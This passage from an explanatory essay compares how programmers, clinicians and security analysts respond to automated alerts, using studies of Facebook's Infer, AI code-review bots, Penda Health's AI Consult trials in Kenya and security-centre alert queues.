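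At first, Infer ran once a night on all the code of Facebook's Android app and produced a list of faults. Infer's developers checked the list by hand and believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false. They assigned 20 to 30 of the faults to the programmers who seemed best able to fix them, but the programmers acted on almost none.

The developers then had Infer check each code change when a programmer submitted it for review by colleagues, who read and comment on a change before it joins the shared code. Infer posted its findings as comments in the same discussion, usually within 15 to 20 minutes. Programmers now fixed over 70% of the reported faults, although the analysis and its rate of false reports had not changed. In a post about the tool, Facebook said that programmers fixed around 80%.

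Facebook's programmers gave two reasons. First, a fault from the nightly list interrupted their current work and made them recall code they might not have touched for months, whereas during review they were already thinking about the code and expecting comments on it. Second, it was clearer during review who should fix a fault, since a fault in a new change almost always concerns the person who wrote the change. The original author of code on the nightly list might have left the company.

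Both reasons reduce the effort of checking, *C*, in the rule that checking is worthwhile when *p* × *B* > *C*. If 80% of reports are true, the benefit of a fix has to be more than 1.25 times the effort of a check. Suppose a programmer needs 40 minutes to get back into old code but only four to check a change written that morning. A fix would then have to save more than 50 minutes of trouble in the old code and more than five in the new change. Many minor faults would be worth fixing only during review. A late fix to a mobile app is also worth less, because it reaches users only when they install a new version.

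Twenty to thirty reports is a small sample, but chance can't plausibly explain a jump from almost none to over 70%. Differences between the faults might explain part of the jump. The nightly run covered everything already in the app, while the review comments covered only faults that a change had just introduced. Some of the older faults may have gone years without causing a crash, and programmers may have sensibly left them alone. Colleagues could also see Infer's comments during review, which may have made the comments harder to ignore.

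Reports with a lower fix rate can still be useful. Programmers fixed only about half of the faults Infer found in code that runs several tasks at once, but they told Infer's developers that they valued these reports because such faults are hard to find in other ways.

Lists can work when someone is assigned to read them. Facebook's security analyser, Zoncolan, comments directly on a programmer's change only for the types of fault it detects most reliably. It sends less certain findings about a change to an on-call security engineer and puts others on a list that security engineers search and sort. In six months, Facebook stopped 211 severe faults at the review stage and found another 122 through the list. Staff acted on nearly 80% of Zoncolan's reports overall.

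### Comments from AI code reviewers

Language-model code reviewers also comment while a change is under review. If good timing were enough, developers should act on most of these comments, as they did with Infer's.

The largest recent count, *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), examined comments by three AI tools on 341 open-source projects. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) describes a company's own review bot, and *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) identifies the company as Beko. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites an estimate for Google's AutoCommenter, which checks code against the company's written guidelines. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) covers review bots on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and compares a project's newcomers with its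 most experienced contributors.

| AI reviewer | What researchers counted | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Bot at Beko | Developers accepted and implemented the comment | 73.8% |
| Copilot, Cursor and Codex | A person marked the discussion as resolved or wrote that the issue was fixed | 71% |
| AutoCommenter at Google | Estimated resolution of the comment | about 40% |
| Bots on GitHub, newcomers' changes | Contributors addressed the comment | 16% |
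| Bots on GitHub, most experienced contributors' changes | Contributors addressed the comment | 3.3% |

The top two rates are similar to Infer's, but the others are far lower, even though the comments arrive at the same stage of the work. Timing alone evidently doesn't get people to respond. Experienced contributors may learn little from a bot's comments, as cardiologists may from a statin reminder.

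The rates also measure different things. On GitHub, marking a discussion as resolved takes one click, and a programmer can do it after rejecting the advice. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* distinguishes more generally between applying an edit, closing a discussion and repairing the fault. It also describes the Beko figure as comments "resolved", which is a weaker claim than saying developers implemented them. The 71% is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how often programmers followed the advice. Cynthia and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which 60% to 70% of AI comments stayed unresolved.

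Google's figure of 7.5%, which often appears beside these rates, is the share of all reviewers' comments that programmers dealt with by applying an edit suggested by a machine-learning model. It therefore doesn't measure how often people reject criticism from an AI reviewer.

Programmers respond more often when a comment makes the fix easy. In Cynthia's study, the strongest predictor of resolution was an inline code suggestion, which the programmer can apply directly, while long and complex comments were resolved less often. Contributors on GitHub also addressed more comments when over half of the text was code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that AI reviewers offered code suggestions in 56.6% of review conversations, compared with 20.8% for human reviewers. But a ready-made edit makes a comment much easier to accept and not much easier to check, so it may also lead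 programmers to accept wrong advice.

Programmers seldom explained why they left comments unresolved. Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments had a reply. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 of these discussions and found that the most common reasons were that the suggestion was wrong or that the programmer had designed the code that way on purpose. Programmers who didn't reply may have had other reasons, such as thinking the comment too trivial to answer.

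The technology company ByteDance uses programmers' failure to respond to decide which automated review comments to stop making. *BitsAI-CR* (2025) describes how the company's review system measures the share of flagged lines that programmers later change. If comments under a rule are usually correct but programmers rarely change the code, the company removes the rule. In the terms used earlier, *p* is high but *B* is too small. This measure can mislead because programmers may change a line for unrelated reasons, as *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* notes, or may wrongly ignore a rule that matters.

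High acceptance can also come with delays. At Beko, the average time to close a proposed change rose from 5 hours 52 minutes before the bot to 8 hours 20 minutes afterwards. But it fell by almost half in one project, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the bot's effect from changes in the work itself.

### One alternative or several

A prompt's content, like its form and timing, can affect how people respond. Many alerts advise against a decision and suggest an alternative. In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) tested whether suggesting more than one alternative helps. They randomly assigned 402 US physicians to see either one alternative or several in two online scenarios.

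In the first scenario, the physician was about to refer a patient with a painful hip to a surgeon. The alternative was to refer the patient and also try another anti-inflammatory painkiller. In the second, a patient with back pain asked for more oxycodone, an opioid, and an alert suggested an anti-inflammatory drug instead.

| Scenario | Chose an alternative when offered one | When offered two or more |
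|---|---|---|
| Hip pain | 57.5% | 67.8% |
| Back pain, with an alert | 30.5% | 56.4% |
| Both | 44.0% | 62.1% |

Listing more than two alternatives made little difference. In the back-pain scenario, 55.2% of physicians chose an alternative when the alert listed two, 58.8% when it listed three and 55.2% when it listed four. This pattern is evidence against careless clicking. If physicians had picked at random from the list, including the opioid, the share choosing an alternative would have risen from 50% with one alternative to 67% with two, 75% with three and 80% with four.

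The result contradicts a well-known 1995 experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir, in which adding a second alternative to physicians' original plan reduced the share who chose an alternative from 47% to 28%. The usual lesson was to offer few options. Altinger and colleagues used more specific options and a more varied group of physicians, and they cite an earlier study that also failed to reproduce the 1995 result. They suggest that physicians may group the drugs, so that several anti-inflammatories against one opioid look like a recommendation.

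Adding options to every alert would be premature. The physicians were not treating real patients and saw no other alerts on the screen, and a longer list takes more time to read. Altinger and colleagues also designed the scenarios so that keeping the original plan was reasonable. The trial shows that a second option can move physicians away from their plan, but not that their decisions improved.

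### Who delivers the advice

The wider evidence on drug alerts seems at first to contradict the Vanderbilt trial. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed 39 articles, excluding hard stops. In the comparable studies, prescribers accepted an average of 38.67% of advice from pop-ups and 61.57% of advice delivered in other ways.

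Of the seven alternatives, four sent the alert to a pharmacist, who could then advise the prescriber. Two used fax or post, and one let prescribers start the check themselves. Because most were not on-screen notes, the comparison is weak evidence on whether a pop-up works better than a passive note. A possible explanation for the difference, from Hussain and colleagues, is that pharmacists filter out irrelevant alerts and phrase the rest more politely. The filtering could account for much of it, because prescribers who receive only useful advice will accept a larger share of that advice.

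Prescribers don't always agree when a pharmacist is involved, either. In the Pennsylvania trial, they usually went ahead despite the pharmacists' calls. That trial concerned a single drug combination that prescribers sometimes had good reason to use, while the pharmacists in Hussain's review mostly advised on things like antibiotics and doses for patients with weak kidneys.

Hussain and colleagues looked at three changes to the pop-ups themselves: ranking warnings by severity, adding buttons for common corrections, and requiring a reason for an override. None appeared to raise acceptance, but few studies tested each feature, and their settings varied too much to rule out a modest effect. AI Consult, a language-model tool in Kenyan clinics, also ranks its warnings by severity, using colours.

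Researchers also disagree about how to count acceptance. Some count clicks inside the pop-up, while others check the patient's chart for a later change to the prescription. Three studies in the review did both.

| Study | Acceptance by clicks | Acceptance by chart search |
|---|---|---|
| Woods and colleagues | 26% | 41% |
| Slight and colleagues | 40% | 66% |
| McCoy and colleagues | 18% | 47% |

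Doctors evidently often close an alert and then make the correction elsewhere. In Seoul, reading the charts lowered the measured acceptance instead. Clicks can also overstate the response when they record only an intention. Hussain and colleagues cite research that found evidence of monitoring in just 36% of cases where a prescriber had promised to monitor the patient. That gap is even larger than the one at Vanderbilt between deciding to screen and documenting it. Researchers can find such broken promises by searching the charts, but they may then credit the alert with changes that the doctor would have made anyway.

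## AI Consult: a language model that checks every visit in Kenyan clinics

Researchers usually have to search a patient's chart after the visit to find out whether the clinician fixed a problem or only closed the alert. AI Consult, a tool used in a chain of Kenyan clinics, does part of this checking during the visit. A language model reviews the record, comments on it, and reviews it again after the clinician changes something. Researchers can therefore use the tool's logs to see whether the model still finds the same problem when the visit ends.

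Penda Health, which runs the clinics, built the tool for its clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised year of practice. They treat patients of all ages with almost any complaint, often without a senior colleague to ask. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour.

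### How the tool checks a visit

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how each check works. The officer types notes into the electronic record as usual. When the officer moves on from one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines), the record software sends everything entered so far, minus the patient's identifying details, to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. It also sends standing instructions that describe Penda's clinics, summarise treatment guidelines and give examples of problems that deserve each level of alert. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

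| Colour | Meaning | What appears | What the officer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A ringing bell | Nothing, but can click to read the advice |
| Red | Safety-critical concern | A pop-up | View and acknowledge it before continuing |

Yellow alerts are passive and red alerts are interruptive. An officer who has acknowledged a red alert can still carry on with the original plan, so neither is a hard stop. If the officer changes the entry instead, the model checks it again. The colour usually drops to yellow or green when the change has dealt with the problem.

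The model responded about 7.5 times per visit in Penda's first large study, so the tool would be unusable if every response interrupted the clinician. Optional alerts can still change a patient's care. Njeri had attributed a four-month-old boy's fever and stuffy nose to a cold when a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

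### Problems that Penda found in testing

The first version, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when an officer pressed a button. Korom and colleagues report that officers used it in about 60% of visits. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower figure, 46.8% of 78,366 visits between July and September 2024. Robert Korom, Penda's chief medical officer, told TIME that officers didn't always have time to read the text and often felt they didn't need guidance. People are also least likely to ask about mistakes they don't suspect, which is a weakness of any tool that gives advice only on request.

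Physicians who reviewed 1,469 records from the on-request version judged that 99% of the advice followed local guidelines, but officers changed nothing in response in 62% of these visits. The reviewers also found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 records, and officers appeared to have adopted at least part of them in 67 of those records (58%). Potentially harmful advice therefore seems to have influenced officers at least as often as advice in general. This could be automation bias, although officers may sometimes have planned the same treatment anyway. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed as a result.

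Penda's own audit of the same version had found no unsafe responses among the 99 it could score. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, as in the larger review, the chance of finding none in 99 would be about 1 in 3,000. The two sets of reviewers must have used different standards or seen different kinds of cases.

In the second version, Penda made the checks automatic. It first tried running them only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda then moved the check to the moment an officer leaves a field in the record, so that the advice came closer to the decision. Facebook made a similar change when it moved bug reports into code review.

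At first, the automatic checks gave red alerts when notes lacked details of the patient's history that officers at Penda did not normally record. The details were medically reasonable to ask for, but to act on every alert, officers would have had to drastically change how they wrote their notes. Penda relaxed the standard for histories and kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse.

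Another fault could cause a loop of red alerts. An officer might be typing the clinical notes when a red alert appeared about an earlier field. Acknowledging the alert counted as leaving the current field, so the software sent the half-written notes to the model. The model could then flag them as incomplete, which produced another red alert to acknowledge. Engineers fixed this by no longer running a check when an officer acknowledged an alert.

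Before Penda added the green tick, officers paused after each entry in case a warning was still on its way. When many officers used the tool at once, responses became too slow to be useful, and engineers had to rework the software to bring the average response time below three seconds. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) adds that the tool flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, although Penda does not routinely measure children's blood pressure.

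To correct such faults, Penda can't raise a numerical threshold, as a hospital can with a sepsis model, because AI Consult doesn't have one. Penda instead changes what counts as red by rewriting the instructions and the examples in them, and it needs further testing to find out whether the new wording has removed the right alerts.

### Fewer errors in the first study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the automatic version to a random half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the model ran in the background and Penda logged its responses without showing them. The study involved 106 clinicians and, by its headline count, 39,849 visits. (The group sizes in the paper add up to 39,579, and two swapped digits probably explain the difference.)

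A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which officers had the tool. Korom and colleagues counted either of the two lowest scores on a five-point scale as an error. They treated the first month as a settling-in period and based their main results on the next seven weeks.

| Type of error | Relative reduction, main period | 95% confidence interval | Relative reduction, first month |
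|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% | 16.7% |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% | 13.8% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% | 6.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% | 4.3% |

The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits and one treatment error for every 13.9. Combined with the relative reductions, these figures mean that, by the panel's standard, officers made diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without it.

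That standard was not very consistent. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.22 for treatment errors and 0.23 for diagnostic errors. Random disagreement of this kind affects both groups and tends to hide a real difference, so it probably did not produce the result.

A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the notes. By the end of the study, a typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. An officer who wrote down more answers would look more careful than a colleague who had asked the same questions. Korom and colleagues also had two language models rate the notes, and those ratings showed larger reductions in treatment errors (21.5% and 19.1%) than the physicians' ratings did. The researchers acknowledge that this may be because officers had already been revising their notes in response to feedback from a language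 model.

Visits also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. With one treatment error avoided per 13.9 visits, the extra time comes to roughly 48 minutes per error avoided. This is a rough upper estimate, since the extra time also went into better histories and diagnoses.

OpenAI, which had a stake in the result, paid for the study, advised on the tool's development, selected the physicians who rated the notes, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Several authors worked for OpenAI and most of the others for Penda. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much these interests could have affected the main comparison, but an independent test is still needed.

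### Red alerts that officers left unresolved

Penda used the repeated checks to measure what happened after a red alert. It counted a visit as "left in red" if the model's last response in any category was still red. It calculated the same measure for officers without the tool, using the model responses that were hidden from them.

| | With AI Consult, start | With AI Consult, end | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
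| Visits in which a first check was red | 45% | 35% | 45% to 50% throughout |
| Visits left in red | 35% to 40% | 20% | 35% to 40% at the start, about 40% later |

In the first weeks, showing officers the alerts made almost no difference to how visits ended. Penda's managers read a selection of the red alerts, judged most of them sound, and set out to change how officers responded. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others weekly. Penda showed officers their own left-in-red rates and how they ranked among peers, and praised those who did well. It also asked officers who wrote up visits afterwards to type their notes during the visit, because some patients had already collected their medicines by the time an alert appeared.

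The unresolved share then fell to 20%. Korom and colleagues credit this active rollout and improvements to the tool's reliability. Penda had made the software faster and the red alerts more reliably visible at around the same time, so the effects of the coaching and the repairs can't be separated. The most responsive tenth of officers got their unresolved share down to zero, while the share among the least responsive fell at first and then rose again.

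The fall in initial red alerts, from 45% to 35%, is harder to explain by repairs, because any change to the instructions would also have affected the hidden alerts in the comparison group, and their rate stayed steady. Officers with the tool had evidently learned to avoid some red alerts before they appeared. They may have become better clinicians, learned how to write notes that drew fewer red alerts, or both. Either way, this is the opposite of desensitisation, at least over 11 weeks in which managers were watching the numbers.

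Leaving a visit in red did go with worse care, as the physicians' ratings show.

| Final colour in that category | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors | Errors in choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

The colours were informative about diagnosis and treatment but not about tests, so an officer who ordered more tests because of a red alert may have gained little. Physicians also found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended with a green tick for treatment (bottom row), so an officer who took the tick as proof of good treatment would often have been wrong.

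### Two deaths

Penda's staff filed 12 patient-safety reports during the study, seven about patients of officers with the tool and five about other patients. Each group included one death. The patient who died in the group with the tool was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The model produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but nobody knows whether the officer saw them. The infant died early in the first month, before Penda recorded acknowledgements of alerts and when red alerts did not always appear on the screen.

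The other patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The model flagged that the heart and lungs needed closer examination, but this officer was in the comparison group and could not see the alerts. Korom and colleagues describe both deaths as potentially preventable with correct use of the tool.

These cases support only limited conclusions. Nearly half of all visits began with a red alert, so its presence in the record of a patient who died is not surprising in itself. The alerts' content is stronger evidence because it addressed the danger each patient was in. However, the reviewers knew how the cases had ended, and they could not establish that oxygen or a closer examination would have saved either patient. Penda found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm, but in three other cases the tool had failed to suggest something safer. In one of these, a woman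 in early pregnancy received an unsuitable medicine.

### A randomised trial of treatment failure

Four days after the first study ended, a mostly different group of researchers began a trial to test whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

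Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment failure meant the patient had returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the officer was in.

| | With AI Consult | Without it |
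|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The trial found no significant difference in treatment failures (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). There were slightly more failures with the tool, and the unadjusted odds ratio was 1.08. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but the 23% is a reduction in odds that appears only after adjustment.

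### How adjustment can reverse a result

The raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions because the researchers randomised officers rather than patients. Clinics had only six or seven officers on average, so the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics by chance. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. Clinics serve different neighbourhoods, and their patients may differ in how often treatment fails.

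In the invented example below, the tool cuts the failure rate by a quarter at both clinics.

| | Patients with the tool | Failures | Patients without it | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 1,000 | 30 (3.0%) | 400 | 16 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 400 | 3 (0.75%) | 1,000 | 10 (1.0%) |
| Total | 1,400 | 33 (2.4%) | 1,400 | 26 (1.9%) |

The totals make the tool look harmful because most of its patients came from the clinic where failure was common anyway. A comparison within each clinic removes this distortion. The trial's statistical model makes a similar adjustment by allowing each clinic and officer a different underlying failure rate. It also keeps a few officers with very many patients from dominating the result.

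Uneven clinics are a likely but unconfirmed explanation, because Agweyu and colleagues do not give failure rates by clinic for each group. They do report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than 14 independent results would be, because with about 12 failures per clinic, the method pulls each clinic's estimate strongly towards the overall average, so the results are far from independent.

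The adjusted ratio is still the better guide to the tool's effect, because the raw ratio also reflects differences between clinics. The researchers estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the advice safe and appropriate in 918 cases (494 definitely and 424 mostly), neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

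If partial adherence counts as acceptance, the override rate was 23%, far lower than the usual range for rule-based drug warnings. The rate rises to 80.5%, which is typical of such warnings, if only full adherence counts.

The physicians then judged whether the officer's decision was justified. The numbers in the trial's flow diagram add up to this breakdown:

| Officer's response | Alerts | Justified | Not justified |
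|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |
| Total | 1,000 | 284 (28.4%) | 716 (71.6%) |

"Justified" here describes only the decision whether to follow the alert, not the patient's treatment as a whole, so the table does not show that 72% of these patients received bad care. The 28.4% covers all justified decisions, most of which were to follow the advice, so it is not the share of overrides that were appropriate. Among alerts that officers did not follow at all, the physicians considered only 18 of 232 decisions (8%) justified.

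The trial's methods section gives no criteria for this judgement. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), the sponsor's summary of the trial plan, says only that experts would review how well the advice matched safe and effective practice. The physicians seem to have expected officers to follow sound advice completely, since they rejected 87% of the decisions to follow it only partly or not at all.

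That is a strict test, because safe advice is not always worth the effort. One red alert that OpenAI published concerned a patient with tonsillitis whose blood test also showed anaemia. It recommended reconsidering the diagnosis, looking for a cause, considering iron tests and adding the anaemia to the treatment plan. The officer added iron-deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses. An officer who stops there has followed only part of the advice, but may have good reason to postpone further tests. Cost may be one such reason, since patients paid cash for over 40% of visits in the first study.

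Njeri finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. So, in the rule for checking alerts, the chance that an alert is true (*p*) may be high, while the benefit of acting on it (*B*) is often small. The physicians' ratings of safety and appropriateness are mainly evidence about *p*.

Some features of language-model advice may also discourage officers from following it. The advice can change each time the model checks the record, whereas a fixed rule gives the same warning whenever the same order appears. One officer in the first study complained that "it keeps on changing the approach of management". Another kept getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after documenting that the patient vomited everything taken by mouth.

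These points can excuse some of the 701 decisions that the physicians rejected, but probably not most of them. Hospital drug-warning systems often produce too many poor alerts, and doctors are often right to dismiss them. AI Consult's advice was mostly sound, and the physicians thought officers should have acted on much more of it. By comparison, the physicians thought officers were wrong to follow the advice in only 15 of the 195 cases where they followed it fully.

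### Better notes without better outcomes

The trial confirmed that officers with AI Consult wrote better notes. In 2,000 visits that the physicians reviewed, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult. These ratings make the lack of a clear benefit for patients harder to explain.

Part of the improvement may have been in the written records and not in the care patients received. Agweyu and colleagues found little change in the specific actions they measured. Officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a fever when they had the tool and to 79% when they didn't, and the tool made them no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or start treating it. These comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed modest improvements. Spending on antibiotics did fall by 15 US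 cents per patient, more than the four cents per patient that the model cost to run. However, the researchers did not plan that analysis in advance, and a switch to cheaper antibiotics could explain the fall.

Partial adherence probably reduced any benefit too. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, whereas in the first study Penda had coached officers and ranked them. Before that coaching began, treatment errors had fallen by only 4.3%, which could have been due to chance. But partial adherence can't be the whole explanation, because officers in the trial used the advice enough that the physicians rated their treatment plans more highly.

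The rarity of treatment failure matters more. In the first study, physicians found treatment errors in about half of visits, yet only 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Most of what the physicians called errors must therefore cause no visible harm within two weeks, often because the patient would have recovered anyway. If the tool reduced failures in the same proportion as treatment errors, by 12.7%, the rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.75%, or 2.5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. That reduction is well within the range of effects consistent with the trial's results.

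A trial of this size had little chance of detecting such a change. The researchers had chosen the size on the assumption that the tool would halve the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. The table shows roughly how many patients a trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting smaller effects. These estimates use the trial's allowance for patients seen by the same officer.

| Reduction in failures from a 2% rate | Patients needed |
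|---|---|
| 50%, as planned | 7,000 |
| 23%, close to the adjusted estimate | 40,000 |
| 12.7%, in line with treatment errors in the first study | 134,000 |

The planned number was higher, at 9,000, partly to allow for patients lost to follow-up. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The trial was therefore too small to distinguish a slight benefit from none, which is enough to explain its result without any conflict between the two studies.

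The trial's outcome measure may miss some improvements or count them as failures. For example, treating high blood pressure prevents strokes over years, not within 14 days. In the first study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. This comparison was unplanned, and other differences between the patients may explain the result, but Korom and colleagues suspect that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicines they expect. If they do, a tool that prevents needless prescriptions could lead more patients to return with a complaint, which the trial could count as treatment failure.

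The two groups in the trial may also have been more alike than intended. Officers in both groups worked in the same clinics and could discuss cases. Some officers in the comparison group may have used AI Consult in the earlier study and kept the habits they learned from it. A configuration error also briefly gave others in that group access to the tool, but it affected only 45 visits.

Both studies tested versions of GPT-4o that are now old. According to OpenAI, the first study used a version from August 2024, and the trial used one from May 2025. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, since slower reasoning models might respond after the officer has moved on. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to do better and describe their results as a benchmark for a particular time.

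A more capable model could catch some of the treatment errors that received a green tick. It could do less to make red alerts safer, because the physicians already approved of 92% of the advice in them and officers followed all of that advice in only a fifth of cases. Officers who answered Penda's survey asked for fewer prompts, faster responses, and advice that matched Kenyan guidelines and the drugs their clinics had in stock.

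## Alert queues in security operations centres

In a security operations centre (SOC), a team watches an organisation's computers and networks for intruders. Alerts collect in a shared queue that analysts work through during a shift, whereas AI Consult comments on a visit while the officer is still writing it up. Analysts can close an alert as harmless, investigate it, or escalate it to someone more senior.

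The alerts come from tools such as antivirus software and intrusion detection systems, which compare network traffic with known signs of attack. Many centres also feed these alerts into a central system that raises its own alert when several signs coincide.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts at a large university investigate a typical alert. They check whether an outside address has a bad reputation, search the logs for the internal device that contacted it, and trace that device to its owner. Each step uses a different system, and analysts spend much of a shift copying values between browser tabs. Judging the alert takes a small fraction of the time.

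An alert in a queue usually concerns something that has already happened, and it doesn't interrupt the analyst the way a pop-up interrupts a doctor during the decision it concerns. An analyst can therefore ignore the alert by never opening it, in which case nobody has judged it and an override rate based on clicks would leave it out. Analysts also have to divide their attention among alerts across a whole shift. The time-budget rule from primary care still applies, but they have to choose which alerts to open based on little more than a title and a severity rating.

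### How many alerts go unopened

The most quoted figures come from Vectra AI's *2023 State of Threat Detection* (2023), a survey the company commissioned of 2,000 analysts at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. The analysts estimated that their teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them, and that 83% of all alerts were false positives. Vectra sells threat-detection software, so it had a commercial interest in showing that existing tools produce too much noise.

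The 83% figure is especially hard to interpret. Analysts can't know whether an alert they never opened was false, so they must have been generalising from the ones they did open. Vectra's press release, carried in GlobeNewswire's *Research Reveals Significant Disconnect* (2023), instead describes the figure as the share of analysts who reported that alerts were false. If 83% of 4,484 alerts a day were false, the other 762 would be true. An average organisation does not have that many break-ins a day, so the "true" alerts must include many that need no urgent response.

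TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026), a newer survey with similar problems, reports that organisations receive an average of 4,330 alerts a day and that seven staff investigate 37% of them. That would be 229 investigations per person, or about two minutes each in an eight-hour day. Few people could complete the university's steps that quickly, so either software handles many of these alerts or "investigate" includes a glance. The survey's sponsor, Crogl, sells an AI platform for this work.

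*AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that nearly half of alerts go uninvestigated in many organisations. The surveys consistently show that a large share of alerts goes unexamined, but there is little reason to trust their exact percentages.

Logs from one US supercomputing centre provide a firmer count. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers 115 million alerts collected there over four years, or about 79,000 a day, which is more than any team could open. Slides by Yang (2024) record 227 reports of true attacks at the centre over 20 years. Even if all 227 had happened in the four years of logs, there would have been about half a million alerts for each. This ratio doesn't give the positive predictive value, because one attack can set off many alerts.

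### Correct alerts about harmless events

Part of the confusion over false positives is about the term's meaning. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 people from seven centres, mostly in the UK. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often produced false positives. One respondent said that one alert in 100 was a real threat, while another counted 50 in 200 as legitimate.

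The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alerts that are false positives. The interviews suggest that most of these are benign triggers, which are technically correct alerts with a harmless local explanation. For example, a tool may correctly report an outdated version of Java that a company keeps because its older systems need it. Analysts distinguished benign triggers from false alarms, in which nothing relevant to security has happened.

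In another example, a rule looks for "drop table", a database command that attackers use to destroy data. One customer sold drop-leaf tables, and every sale set off the alert. The analysts couldn't switch the rule off, because it might also catch a real attack.

False alarms and benign triggers need different remedies. A supplier can reduce false alarms by writing better rules, but usually can't know that a customer sells tables or has no network traffic on Fridays because its staff are in Dubai. People in the customer's organisation know these things but may not pass them on to the analysts. One team investigated a surge of unusual traffic before learning that someone had installed a new security tool without telling them.

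The distinction may also explain why an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that practitioners did not consider false positives a major problem. Analysts who regard a benign trigger as a correct alert might not count it as a false positive, even though it takes up their time.

Organisations and analysts often choose to ignore benign triggers. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, call this a rational response to experience. They describe a submarine's security display that lists signs of a hidden intruder alongside alerts that date from the system's installation and never clear.

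One of Alahmadi's interviewees noted that harmless activity can look exactly like malware. An analyst who closes every alert of a familiar type will therefore also close the rare one that an attacker caused. The closing record alone doesn't show whether an analyst is closing alerts by type or has become desensitised to them.

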